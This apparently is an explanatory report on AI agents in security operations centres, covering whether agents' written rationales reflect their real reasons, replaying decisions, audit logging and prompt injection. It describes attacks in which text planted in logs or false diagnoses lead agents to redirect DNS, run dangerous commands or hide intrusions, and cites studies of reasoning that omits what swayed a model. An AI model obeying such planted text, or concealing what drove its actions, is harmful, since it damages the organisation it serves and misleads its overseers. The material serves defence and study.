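Establishing why the agent acted is much harder. The model read both the ticket and the bulletin, but the log doesn't show how much either affected its decision. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how agents investigate before they act, distinguishes the evidence that visibly supports an action from what the model relied on. In its experiments, agents sometimes acted even when the researchers withheld the decisive evidence. A log that contains good grounds for isolation therefore doesn't prove that the agent needed those grounds to act.

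### Why the rationale may not be the cause

A language model writes its rationale in the same way as any other text. If it writes the rationale after requesting the isolation, the rationale can't have caused the request. Reasoning written beforehand can cause the request, because the model reads it when choosing the action. But the model also reads the bulletin at that point, and the bulletin can affect the choice without appearing in the reasoning.

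*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for written reasoning to account for an answer. The reasoning must contain enough information to arrive at the answer, it must include everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and the answer must depend on the reasoning. Reasoning can meet any of these conditions without meeting the others. The agent's rationale for isolating the payroll server seems to meet the first, since a large transfer to an unknown address at night is reason enough to suspect theft, but it may fail the other two.

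To test whether a model's reasoning leaves out something that affected its answer, researchers often ask the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Young (2026) ran this test in *Lie to Me* on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for the lowest-scoring model, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, and 89.9% for the highest, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 using the same kinds of hint.

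The acknowledgement rate also depends on which text a reviewer can see. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text, which they write before answering, but in only 28.6% of their answers. A SOC that keeps only its agent's closing report, or whose provider withholds the thinking text, could lose most of this evidence. The exact figures are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

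A SOC agent gets most of its information through tools, and its reasoning seems to be less complete when information arrives that way. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. They added material revealing the reader's preferences, either in the user's message or, in identical words, as the result of a tool call. Among the answers that followed those preferences, they counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to do so.

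All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the material came from a tool than when it came from a user's message, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. Instructing the models to name their sources did not reliably fix this. By a related measure, the instruction narrowed the difference for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the difference narrowed mostly because the models left more of the influence of users' messages unrecorded. Tailoring an opinion to a reader is quite different from judging whether a transfer is theft, so the size of the effect may not be the same in a SOC. But the bulletin reached the agent through a tool, as the preferences did in this experiment.

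The reasoning can also include every relevant fact and still not lead to the decision. Wang (2026, *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*) had models play poker and write four labelled lines before each move: their chance of winning, the minimum chance that would justify staying in, the rule they were applying, and their decision. The move contradicted the decision line in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When a program instead extracted the decision from Haiku's ordinary prose, the apparent rate rose to 26.4% because the prose mentioned several possible moves. Some reports of unfaithful reasoning may contain similar measurement errors.

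The decision often did not follow from the other three lines. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 42% and the minimum at 16.7%, and it wrote down a rule that required a raise. It then just matched the bet, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Mistakes like this made up a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could classify, and 99.5% of them were more cautious than the rule. The share was 8% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. A SOC could require its agent to write similar lines and have a program check them for contradictions before the agent acts, but the lines would not explain why the agent errs towards caution.

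There is also evidence that written reasoning does drive actions. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes pairs of file-management tasks that differed only in whether one file was locked. When the researchers swapped the written reasoning between the two versions, the model's next action appeared to follow the reasoning it was given, even when that contradicted the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), summarising earlier research, notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, but that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. The agent in Leeds probably used its total of 31 GB if it had to add up forty transfers in writing to reach it, but its one-sentence verdict that the transfer looked like theft deserves less trust.

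The review should therefore treat the rationale as a hypothesis to test. The obvious test is to run the case again.

### Running the case again

The most repeatable kind of replay uses the model's stored outputs instead of running the model again. *PACE* (2026), which describes a system for enforcing agents' permissions, feeds those outputs back through the surrounding program and checks that every policy decision comes out the same. For the payroll server, this could confirm that the program was right to allow the isolation, but it can't help explain why the model produced the request.

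To learn about the model, the team has to run it, and by then the provider may have updated or retired that version. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, calls a later rerun of a hosted model a new experiment rather than a reproduction. A rerun on the new version doesn't explain what the old version did, but it is still useful because the company needs to know whether its current agent will isolate the server during tonight's backup. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes testing upgrades by giving the new model the recorded tool results from real investigations and comparing its verdicts with the old ones.

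Recorded results cover only the requests the agent made the first time. If the new run searches for the backup provider's name and the old one didn't, there is no stored reply to return. Runs can diverge quickly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers removed the option a web-browsing agent had chosen and ran it again. At the next step, the two runs made the same choice in only 28.1% of pairs. Removing an option is a bigger change than a plain rerun, but the same model can vary even when nothing is changed, for the reasons given earlier.

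In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) measured that variation in 2,957 recorded runs of simulated financial work. Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times for 84% of the problems, but used the same tools in the same order for only 26%. In one case, all three runs quarantined a trade with a negative price, but only one called the tool that escalates the problem to a person. A team that compared only the final decisions would not have seen that two runs skipped the escalation.

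Three matching reruns are also weak evidence of consistency, since an agent that departs from its usual decision one time in ten will still make the same decision in all three 73% of the time.

More reruns give a more precise estimate of how often the agent isolates the server, but they don't explain why it did so at 02:14. Suppose the team still has the original model and reruns it 200 times on the recorded material, and it isolates the server in 124 runs. The estimated isolation rate is about 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 69%. This helps the team decide whether to leave the agent switched on. But in the other 76 runs the agent read the same material and left the server alone, so nothing in that material can explain the difference.

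The team can learn more by changing one thing at a time. Suppose it removes the bulletin and the agent isolates the server in only 30 of 200 runs, or 15%. The bulletin raises the rate by 47 percentage points, although the rationale never mentioned it. Leaving sampling error aside, at most 15 of every 62 isolations would have happened without the bulletin, so it was necessary for at least 47 of them, or about 76%. This is strong evidence about the agent's tendencies, but it gives only a probability that the bulletin was necessary for the isolation at 02:14.

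This method can mislead a team that wants to know which step mattered. Suppose the agent began by looking up the server's time zone, which had no effect. If the team reruns the agent from that step, the agent also makes all its later choices afresh, so the outcome will often change and the lookup will look important. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) proves that in a simple four-step model, this method gives an irrelevant step the same score as the decisive one. Keeping the later random draws fixed reduces the irrelevant step's score to zero, but the decisive step then also scores zero in about one run in ten, because its direct and indirect effects cancel out. A zero therefore doesn't prove that a step was irrelevant, and customers of hosted models often can't fix the random draws anyway.

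Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for chance in another way, using a simulated retailer's back office. They restore the exact state before a chosen step, replace the agent's action and let the same agent continue five times. They then subtract the success rate of five runs that repeat the original action, so that a lucky second attempt doesn't count. This can identify a correction that would have worked, but the corrected step isn't always the original cause of the failure. Even in the simulation, they discarded 40 of 143 recorded runs because the outcomes weren't stable enough. A SOC can build a replica of part of its network, but it can't restore the live network to its exact state at 02:13.

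### What the log has to contain

All these methods depend on what the company stored at the time. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that when an agent works over many steps or sessions, the program running it should write the log, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The program should add a record whenever information moves, including when a tool returns a result, when the program condenses old text to save space, and when the agent stores a memory, takes an action or hands work to another agent. Each record should include a code computed from the previous one, so that later tampering can be detected.

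The following list combines their records with the run settings that Khatchadourian recommends keeping.

| What to store | What it could settle about the payroll server |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings, instructions and tool descriptions | Whether someone had recently changed the agent |
| Full text of each tool result, with its source | Whether the agent saw the backup ticket, and where the bulletin came from |
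| Each tool request, with its inputs, time and result, including failures | Whether the agent tried to reach an analyst first |
| The text before and after any condensing | Whether a rule about payroll near payday was lost |
| Recalled memories and their origins | Whether a note from an earlier incident was in front of the model |
| The permission in force, any approval, and how often the agent had used it | Whether anyone had authorised this isolation |
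| Each policy check and its result | Whether the check passed the isolation or never ran |
| The model's reasoning and final report | Which explanation to test first |

Condensed text is easy to overlook. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which automatic condensing preserved only 17% of users' constraints on average. If the payroll rule had disappeared this way, a log of tool calls would show two searches and then an isolation, with no sign that the rule had existed.

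Shah and Kathrotia tested their design on 240 multi-step runs, half of which contained a planted fault. With the full records, they identified the exact step where the fault began in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7% using only a log of tool calls and 10.8% using records in a standard tracing format. When they removed the links that trace each piece of text to its source, the rate fell to 48.3%. They planted the kinds of faults the records were designed to expose, so faults in real incidents would probably be harder to locate. The records also show where a misleading text came from, but they don't establish that the model acted because of it.

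*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a response system that saves every command, the model's rationale and the result for each incident. To test the rationale, a reviewer would also need the exact text given to the model.

Decision records take up little space. Shah and Kathrotia's average 524 bytes, and writing one typically takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. Storing the full text that an agent reads takes more. If the agent reads 500 kilobytes per investigation and the SOC runs 1,000 investigations a day, the text will add up to about 180 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary disk. Agents that work from screenshots need far more storage.

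The risk to privacy is the more serious drawback. The stored text would include employees' emails, calendars and help-desk tickets, and sometimes their passwords, and keeping it all in one place would make it an attractive target for intruders. NovaFabric scans its recordings for secrets and removes those it recognises, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili lists passwords and most personal data among the things the scanner can miss.

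A system can instead store only a hash of each text, a short code that changes if the text does. The hazard-analysis tool described in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) does this by default to limit the data it keeps. Reviewers can use a hash to check whether a surviving copy of the backup ticket is the one the agent read, but they can't recover the ticket's contents from the hash if the ticket is gone. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping the text that reviewers need in an encrypted or access-controlled store, with hashes elsewhere.

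The company also has to decide how long to keep the text. According to Mahale, the EU's AI Act will require logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months and technical documentation for ten years. These rules apply from December 2027 for many of those systems. For most categories, the Act sets no minimum content for the logs. A SOC's agent may not count as high-risk, but the company in Leeds could also end up keeping documentation for much longer than logs. If investigators discover an intrusion a year after it happened, they may have a full description of the agent but no record of what it did.

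### Who answers for it

A good log can show who gave the agent permission to isolate servers, who last edited its instructions and who supplied the bulletin. Shah and Kathrotia caution that tracing a technical failure is different from assigning legal or organisational responsibility. Whoever approved version 14 of the playbook accepted that it would isolate any server that sent more than 20 GB to an unlisted address. The agent's manager accepted only that it might isolate servers when it judged this necessary so, as with the lockouts, she can answer only for giving that permission.

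The playbook's log also has a gap, because it shows why the software acted but not why the limit is 20 GB. The limit may be based on a year of transfers, or it may be an arbitrary round number. The team can still find it, test it against last year's transfers and change it without knowing where it came from. An agent's instructions also contain unexplained choices, and the model then adds its own weighing of the evidence in every case.

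People also rationalise, and psychologists have long found that they can be confidently wrong about their own reasons. An analyst who isolated the server at 02:14 might give a neat explanation in the morning that had little to do with the decision. So it would be unfair to dismiss an agent's rationale merely because it might be wrong. But the manager can question the analyst, who remembers something of the night. If she questions the agent, the model writes a new explanation from the stored text, which is its only memory of the incident.

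The manager can run the agent 200 times without the bulletin, which she can't do with the analyst. If the log is complete and the model is still available, she may learn more about the agent's decision than about one made by a tired analyst who kept no notes. She could check the playbook's decision in a few minutes.

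## False evidence and planted instructions

The manager can learn how much the bulletin mattered by rerunning the agent, but this won't show whether the bulletin was true. Anyone who wanted to stop the company from paying its staff had a reason to forge such a bulletin.

Attackers can mislead an automated responder with false data, planted instructions or false explanations. To create false data, an intruder on the payroll server could send 31 GB of junk to an unlisted address, which would trigger the large-transfer playbook and isolate the server. A planted instruction is text that a model treats as an order. If the intruder put one in a file name, an agent that listed the files might isolate a different server or close the alert. A false explanation contains no orders, but the agent acts on what it infers from it. The forged bulletin would only describe a gang that steals payroll data,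 and the agent would conclude that it should isolate the server.

Playbooks are vulnerable only to false data, because they use what they look up only to answer questions set in advance. Agents are vulnerable to all three. A playbook that acts on a language model's label falls in between, because planted text can change the label but can't add new steps to the playbook.

The company can tell its agent to treat everything in the logs as evidence and never as orders. If the agent complies, planted instructions fail. A false explanation can still mislead it, because it is supposed to weigh the explanation as evidence.

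### Setting off a playbook on purpose

Automatic blocking had this weakness long before SOCs used agents. In 2007 the security researcher Daniel Cid showed that outsiders could make Fail2ban, DenyHosts and BlockHosts block any address they chose. These tools scanned a server's login records and blocked any address with repeated failures. An outsider could put an innocent address in a field that the server copied into those records, such as the username, and the tools would treat it as the source of the failures. The outsider could therefore cut off a customer or an administrator without access to that person's computer. Stricter rules for reading the records fix this fault.

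Locking an account after several wrong passwords is even easier to abuse, because an outsider needs only a username. In early 2009, the Conficker worm guessed passwords as it spread through Windows networks and locked many employees out of their accounts. Microsoft listed account lockouts among the signs of infection. The worm caused them as a side effect, but someone with a list of usernames could cause them deliberately.

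Neither case involved a SOAR playbook, but a playbook with similar conditions would have the same weakness. The risk depends largely on how hard the conditions are to fake. An outsider who can meet the Leeds playbook's conditions already controls the mailbox, so the company would want the lockout anyway.

Attackers can also arrange the data so that a playbook does nothing. A thief who knows that the large-transfer playbook's limit is 20 GB an hour can take 19 without triggering it.

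### What an attacker can make each one do

An attacker who feeds a playbook false data can trigger only the branches that people wrote. The large-transfer playbook can isolate a server that appears to have sent too much data, but it can't delete a backup or disable the payroll clerk's account. Even so, one branch could do a lot of damage. If a playbook disables accounts after repeated wrong passwords, an attacker could use it to lock out all 1,000 employees in a morning. But a reviewer can find that branch by reading the playbook and limit how many accounts it disables in an hour.

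An attacker who deceives an agent may get it to take any action its permissions allow, against any permitted target. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes the worst case as equivalent to giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. If the Leeds agent can end sessions and disable accounts for 1,000 employees, the attacker has 2,000 possible combinations of action and target.

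Suppose the attacker wants to lock out the payroll clerk. He needs her password to do it through the Leeds playbook, plus an analyst's approval if her account is on the critical list. To do it through the agent, he may only need to get text into records that the agent reads while investigating someone else. The agent has instructions to ask an analyst before disabling a critical account, but those instructions are also text, and the agent may follow the planted text instead.

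The 2,000 combinations are an upper limit, because the attacker still has to get the model to choose the one he wants. The Australian Signals Directorate calls this kind of attack a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few privileges uses a trusted agent to do what he could not do himself. It warns that the logs then look legitimate, because the agent acted under its own identity. The company may therefore be slow to notice a successful attack.

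### Logs that attackers help to write

An agent in a SOC reads text from strangers all day because it investigates what attackers have done, while many other agents do so only occasionally. A web server logs the address a visitor requested and the browser name sent with the request, and a login system logs the username someone tried. The sender chooses all of these values, and a good log preserves them exactly.

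Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that planted text is unusually easy to deliver in a SOC, because the SOC routinely records attacks. An attacker who plants text in a document has to wait for someone to retrieve it, but a single request to a system the SOC monitors can carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it.

Cloud services have the same problem. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, built an agent that investigates whenever someone touches a decoy storage area that no employee has reason to open. If the decoy accepts uploads, intruders can also choose file names for the agent to read. Manivannan and Alharthi recommend separating the fields that the cloud provider generates, such as the identity behind a request, from those that the visitor supplies. Their prototype uses only the provider's fields to decide which events belong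 together. However, it doesn't yet mark off or clean the visitor's text before the model reads it, a step they consider essential before production use.

In August 2026, the startup Tenet Security demonstrated an attack of this sort, called GhostJacking, at the DEF CON hacking conference. An outsider sends a malicious request, which a company's Cloudflare firewall detects and blocks. SecurityWeek reported that the firewall then logs the request word for word, including planted text that, according to SC Media, imitates data from a security scanner. When an analyst later asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent mistakes the text for a real finding. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, the agent points the company's domain at the attacker and reports the issue as resolved, and the attacker can then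 reroute the company's web traffic and email.

Le Fil IA's *La faille de sécurité d'un agent IA ayant détourné le DNS* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, followed the planted text in nine of ten attempts when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tenet had set up the firewall as Cloudflare recommends. In the live demonstration, the coding agent Cursor changed the domain settings. Tenet counted 48 organisations exposed to the attack.

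These were coding agents rather than SOC products, but reviewing blocked requests is ordinary SOC work. The firewall correctly blocked the request, but the damage was still possible because the same agent could read the log and change the domain settings.

### Planted text in simulated security logs

Pandey and Bhujang's May 2026 study measured how often planted text hides an attack from a model that reads logs. The model, GPT-4o-mini, had to label each log entry as harmless or malicious, write a summary, or recommend a response, but it couldn't take any action itself. The planted text succeeded if the model called a malicious entry harmless, left the attack out of the summary or played it down, or recommended doing nothing.

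They tried four kinds of planted text: direct orders to ignore earlier instructions, false claims of authority, imitations of the log's own structure with a forged verdict, and orders disguised as encoded data. They also compared four ways of presenting the logs. The first had no defence. The second put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted. The third added a filter that removed suspicious phrases. The fourth used the tags without the filter and restricted the model's output to a few fixed forms. Combining the four kinds of text, four presentations and three tasks gave 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious entries and 80 harmless ones.

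| Defence | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% |
| Tags and a warning | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% |
| Tags, warning and filter | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% |
| Tags, warning and fixed output | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% |

The averages understate the risk because they give equal weight to all four kinds of text, while an attacker would use whichever works best. Text that looked encoded never worked, and blunt orders never changed a label. If we count only the most successful kind of text for each task, the average success rate is 68% with no defence and 30% with fixed output. By this measure the filter does slightly better than fixed output, at 26%, but the difference could be due to chance.

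Summarising was the most vulnerable task. Text that imitated the log's structure corrupted 96% of summaries without a defence and 38% with fixed output. The corrupted summaries produced without a defence left out the attack, softened it or concluded that nobody needed to act. None explicitly labelled it harmless, so a SOC that checked only for that word would have missed the problem. GPT-4o-mini probably wasn't just bad at summarising, because text that looked encoded caused no failures on the same task.

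This matters even where analysts make all the decisions, because an analyst who reads a summary that omits the attack has no reason to open the log.

A low success rate for planted text protects a SOC better against intruders hiding their activity than against saboteurs trying to trigger a harmful action. If planted text works 12% of the time and each attempt is independent, an intruder who has to hide all five of their log entries will succeed about once in 40,000 tries. Under the same assumptions, a saboteur who needs only one harmful action and plants text in 20 entries will succeed about 92% of the time. The true difference is smaller because real attempts are not independent, and text that works on a model once will often work again. The study measured only hiding, but an agent with response authority also has to withstand sabotage.

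Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst, a program that predicted the model's mistakes from earlier research on prompt injection. It predicted that blunt orders would change 92% of labels on undefended logs, but they changed none. For forged structure in undefended summaries, it predicted 95% and the actual figure was 96%. Across the three tasks, the correlation between its predictions and the real results ranged from 0.22 to 0.47. A SOC therefore can't estimate its own agent's weaknesses from published results for other models. For the same reason, the study's exact percentages are a poor guide to models newer than GPT-4o-mini. The log entries were also synthetic, and the attackers couldn't adjust their text after seeing the model's responses.

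### False explanations for harmful fixes

False explanations can be far more effective. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tested agents that diagnose and repair faults in IT systems. These agents work much like a SOC's agent.

The attacker in these tests had no account and no inside knowledge. The attacker used the public website in ways that caused errors and put chosen text into the error logs. In that text, the attacker blamed the errors on a plausible fault and recommended a fix that would weaken the system by installing software from the attacker's source, going back to a version with known flaws, or loosening a security setting. When there were more than 100 errors in a minute, they also triggered the alert that started the agent, so an agent can be open to false data before its model has read anything.

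Pasquini and colleagues tested this on three applications, using two agent designs and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The agent chose the harmful fix in about 90% of 180 trials. The rate was 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for the newer GPT-4.1, which more often identified repair advice in a log as out of place.

Ordinary prompt injection failed every time. The researchers took ten standard texts that tell a model to ignore its instructions, added the same harmful fixes, and tested them on the combination that had been easiest to fool. In just over half of those runs, the agent recognised an attack and suggested countermeasures. The models had apparently learned to distrust orders in a log but not diagnoses.

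Software that detects prompt injection didn't help much either. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the false explanations, and a research system called DataSentinel caught 15%. Such detectors look for text meant to redirect a model, but a false explanation reads like an engineer's note.

The agents sometimes made the false evidence more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the server software and added it to its report, although the planted text had not mentioned it. An analyst asked to approve the fix would have seen an accurate technical detail supporting a false diagnosis. Pasquini and colleagues didn't test whether people would approve such proposals, so it is unclear how much requiring human approval would have helped.

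The 90% rate may be higher than an attacker would achieve against a system with a real fault. The applications were working normally apart from the errors the attacker caused, so the agent had no real fault to find instead. A trial also counted as a success if the agent merely proposed the harmful fix. But the attacker used a single prepared text and didn't refine it between attempts, and a real attacker could try repeatedly.

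### Removing outsiders' text from the logs

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, that removes outsiders' text before the agent sees it. Before deploying the agent, the defenders send a unique marker through every public entrance to the application and search the telemetry for it to find where outsiders can write. For each log entry containing the marker, a language model drafts a template that separates the outsider's text from the rest. During an incident, AIOpsShield replaces that text with a neutral label, such as "User 12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one username failed 50 times.

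With AIOpsShield, none of the repeated attacks succeeded, and the agent remained about as useful as before. On 12 ordinary faults, tried three times each, it succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the defence and 18 of 36 without it.

The tests reused the earlier attacks, so they don't show how well AIOpsShield would work against an attacker trying to evade it. It can miss a field that the marker never reached or a log entry too irregular for a template. It also doesn't protect against text that arrives another way, such as through a malicious tool.

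A SOC would probably lose more by hiding this text than an IT operations team would. Pasquini and colleagues argue that their attack would also work on SOC agents, but their defence relies on text from outsiders being of little use for diagnosing faults. In security work, that text is often the evidence. Many attacks on websites are visible only in the address the attacker requested. In Leeds, the intruder wrote the mailbox rule that hid messages containing the word "invoice". An agent that saw only "messages containing Text 12" would know that someone was hiding messages, but not that the messages were about money.

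AIOpsShield also doesn't protect the calendar or the help desk, because it covers only telemetry. A thief who had been in the employee's mailbox since Friday could have emailed the help desk about a replacement phone. On Tuesday, the agent would then find a ticket that accounted for the unfamiliar device. The ticket might fool a human analyst too, but she could phone the employee to check.

### Tests on newer models

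GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 date from 2024 and 2025. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026, including Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Each model acted as an agent investigating faults in cloud systems, with tools for running commands. Shah planted harmful commands in 32 logs and reports, mostly disguised as the recommended fix for an error, and gave each document to each model five times. A program intercepted the models' commands to prevent damage. The percentages below are shares of the 160 runs per model.

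| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Noticed the planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 72% |

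Models differed greatly, and the two Claude models did much better than the others. But noticing planted text didn't always stop a model from acting on it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a command as suspicious, removed the part that would have sent data to an outsider, and ran the rest, which changed a setting in a live system.

Shah also tested the models on harmless logs, which helps to interpret the middle column. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands in 18% of runs on harmless logs, about as often as on poisoned ones, so the planted text may not have caused most of its dangerous commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran dangerous commands in none of its runs on harmless logs and in 19.4% of its runs on poisoned ones. The planted text apparently led it to run dangerous commands, although it never ran the exact planted command first.

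Disguise affected the results here, as it had in Barnes's OpenSec simulation. GPT-4o followed one disguised order in all five attempts, but didn't follow an obvious one in any of five. Microsoft's commercial filter caught one of the 32 texts planted in logs and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same texts outside the logs. Shah suggests that timestamps, service names and error codes made the texts look routine.

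Telling the models to investigate without fixing anything reduced the rate at which they ran the planted command to under 2% of runs for every model except Llama, which still ran it in 30%. This instruction is useful for an agent that only writes reports, but a SOC can't give it to an agent that is meant to contain attacks.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% in Shah's test, yet it followed Tenet's planted text in nine of ten attempts. Even with only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%, far above any rate consistent with Shah's 160 runs. The two tests used different tools and texts. Shah wrote 32 texts in advance and tried them on every model, whereas Tenet needed only one that worked and presumably refined it. A low score on a fixed set of texts therefore shows that a model resists those texts, but it is weak evidence that the model would resist a determined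 attacker, who can keep writing new ones.

### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

David C, a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre, concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the database behind it. Programmers can prevent it by passing the text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never runs the text. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text it is given, whether the company or an attacker wrote it.

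Developers of the models largely agree. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using a trained attacker model to find weaknesses in the company's browser agent before criminals do. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as writing that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The comparison is fair, since people also fall for false explanations and companies still employ them. But no researchers in these studies gave the same poisoned logs to human analysts, so we don't know whether agents are easier to fool.

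Training can make attacks harder, as the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 suggests, but more training examples don't always help. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports research in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack. He warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always reword them. He sees more value in watching for failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works.

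The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance describes input filters and similar controls as only a partial remedy. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out most containment. In July 2026 the Directorate was more encouraging about agents in cyber defence, but still listed prompt injection among their risks.

If some attacks will always succeed, a company has to limit what they can achieve. David C relays the rule that while a model processes text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person has. This works well for an assistant that reads a stranger's email. But if a SOC applied the rule strictly, an agent that reads an attacker's requests would have no authority to respond to the incident.

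A SOC could get around this by dividing the work. One model would read the raw logs and return only preset answers to fixed questions, such as whether a mailbox rule hides messages. A separate program with permission to disable accounts would act on those answers. Planted text could still produce a wrong answer, but it could no longer specify the action or the target. The company would lose some of the benefit of an agent, because the program would receive information about the conference in Lisbon only if someone had thought to include a question about travel.

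## Whether playbook review and testing still work

If the company in Leeds split the work between a model that reads and a program that acts, it could check the program as it checks any playbook. A colleague would read it, and the team would run it on test incidents before using it on live accounts. These checks work less well on the model, or on any agent that chooses its own actions.

### What a reviewer relies on

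A playbook's reviewer assumes that the text fixes what the software will do, that a reader can work out that behaviour from the text, and that the approved version is the one that runs. No playbook meets all three assumptions perfectly, because lookups return changing data and a large installation takes effort to follow. But they hold well enough for a colleague to notice, before any attack, that the Leeds playbook closes some alerts it should keep open.

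An agent's behaviour depends on its permissions, its instructions and its model, and the premises don't hold equally for each.

| | Text fixes the behaviour | Reader can work it out | Approved version runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playbook | Yes, for given lookup results | Yes, with effort if it is large | Yes, with version control |
| Agent's permissions | Only what the agent cannot do | Yes | Yes, if systems check them at every request |
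| Agent's instructions | No | Partly | Yes, with version control |
| Agent's model | No readable text | No | Only if the company controls the version |

The company can review permissions much as it always has. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and has write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to patch every machine and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. A reviewer could have asked why a patching agent was able to delete firewall logs, even though she couldn't have predicted the request.

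The reviewer also needs to know when the systems check permissions, because some check only when the agent starts. An agent that started at nine may still be able to disable accounts after the company withdraws that permission at noon.

Reviewing an agent's instructions can also reveal contradictions and missing rules. A reviewer might notice that the agent should disable an account when it is "confident", with no threshold given, and that no rule covers payday. But she can't tell from the instructions how the model will respond once someone adds the missing rule. Most reviewers would have approved adding the SOC's policy to the prompt, yet in the experiment by Barbieri and colleagues, that addition made one model's plans break the policy far more often.

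Nobody can review a model by reading it. For a new model version, the reviewer has only test results and the provider's description.

### Changes that nobody at the company made

Version control, which keeps every past version of a file and records who changed it, satisfies the third premise for playbooks. Splunk, a large vendor of SIEM and SOAR software, stores playbooks in Git, the version control system most programmers use. Splunk suggests using Git to publish playbooks from a development system to a separate production system.

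*CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, from the standards body OASIS, sets rules for playbooks that organisations share. Each version is defined by an identifier and the time of its last modification, and changing any property of the playbook requires a new modification time. Only the original creator may issue new versions, so another organisation that edits the playbook has to give it a new identifier and should record which playbook it came from. Creators can revoke a playbook they no longer consider valid, and can digitally sign one so that recipients can detect tampering.

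The company can treat its agent's instructions and permissions in the same way, and it should include the tool descriptions, which the model also reads. The six agencies warn that agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so an outside supplier could change the agent's behaviour by rewriting a description, without editing the agent's instructions.

The model is harder to keep unchanged. In spring 2026 Microsoft arranged to move agents built in its Copilot Studio automatically from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. According to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a copy of Microsoft's notice, customers had from 30 April to 30 May to test the newer model and could postpone the move once, by 30 days. After that, an agent would run on a different model even if nobody had edited its instructions.

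That notice at least told customers to test their most important agents. Not all updates come with such advice. Microsoft upgraded Security Copilot to support GPT-4.1 in all its features and reported accuracy improvements of up to 50% in some scenarios. An improvement that large means that many answers changed. In *Understanding foundation model changes in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a post on Microsoft's blog, an employee posting as tannerbriggs (2025) assured customers of the office assistant that model updates don't alter their controls, configurations or security commitments, and that they needn't change anything in response. All of that could be true of a SOC agent too, and it might still start locking out travellers after an update, because the new model would use the same permissions differently.

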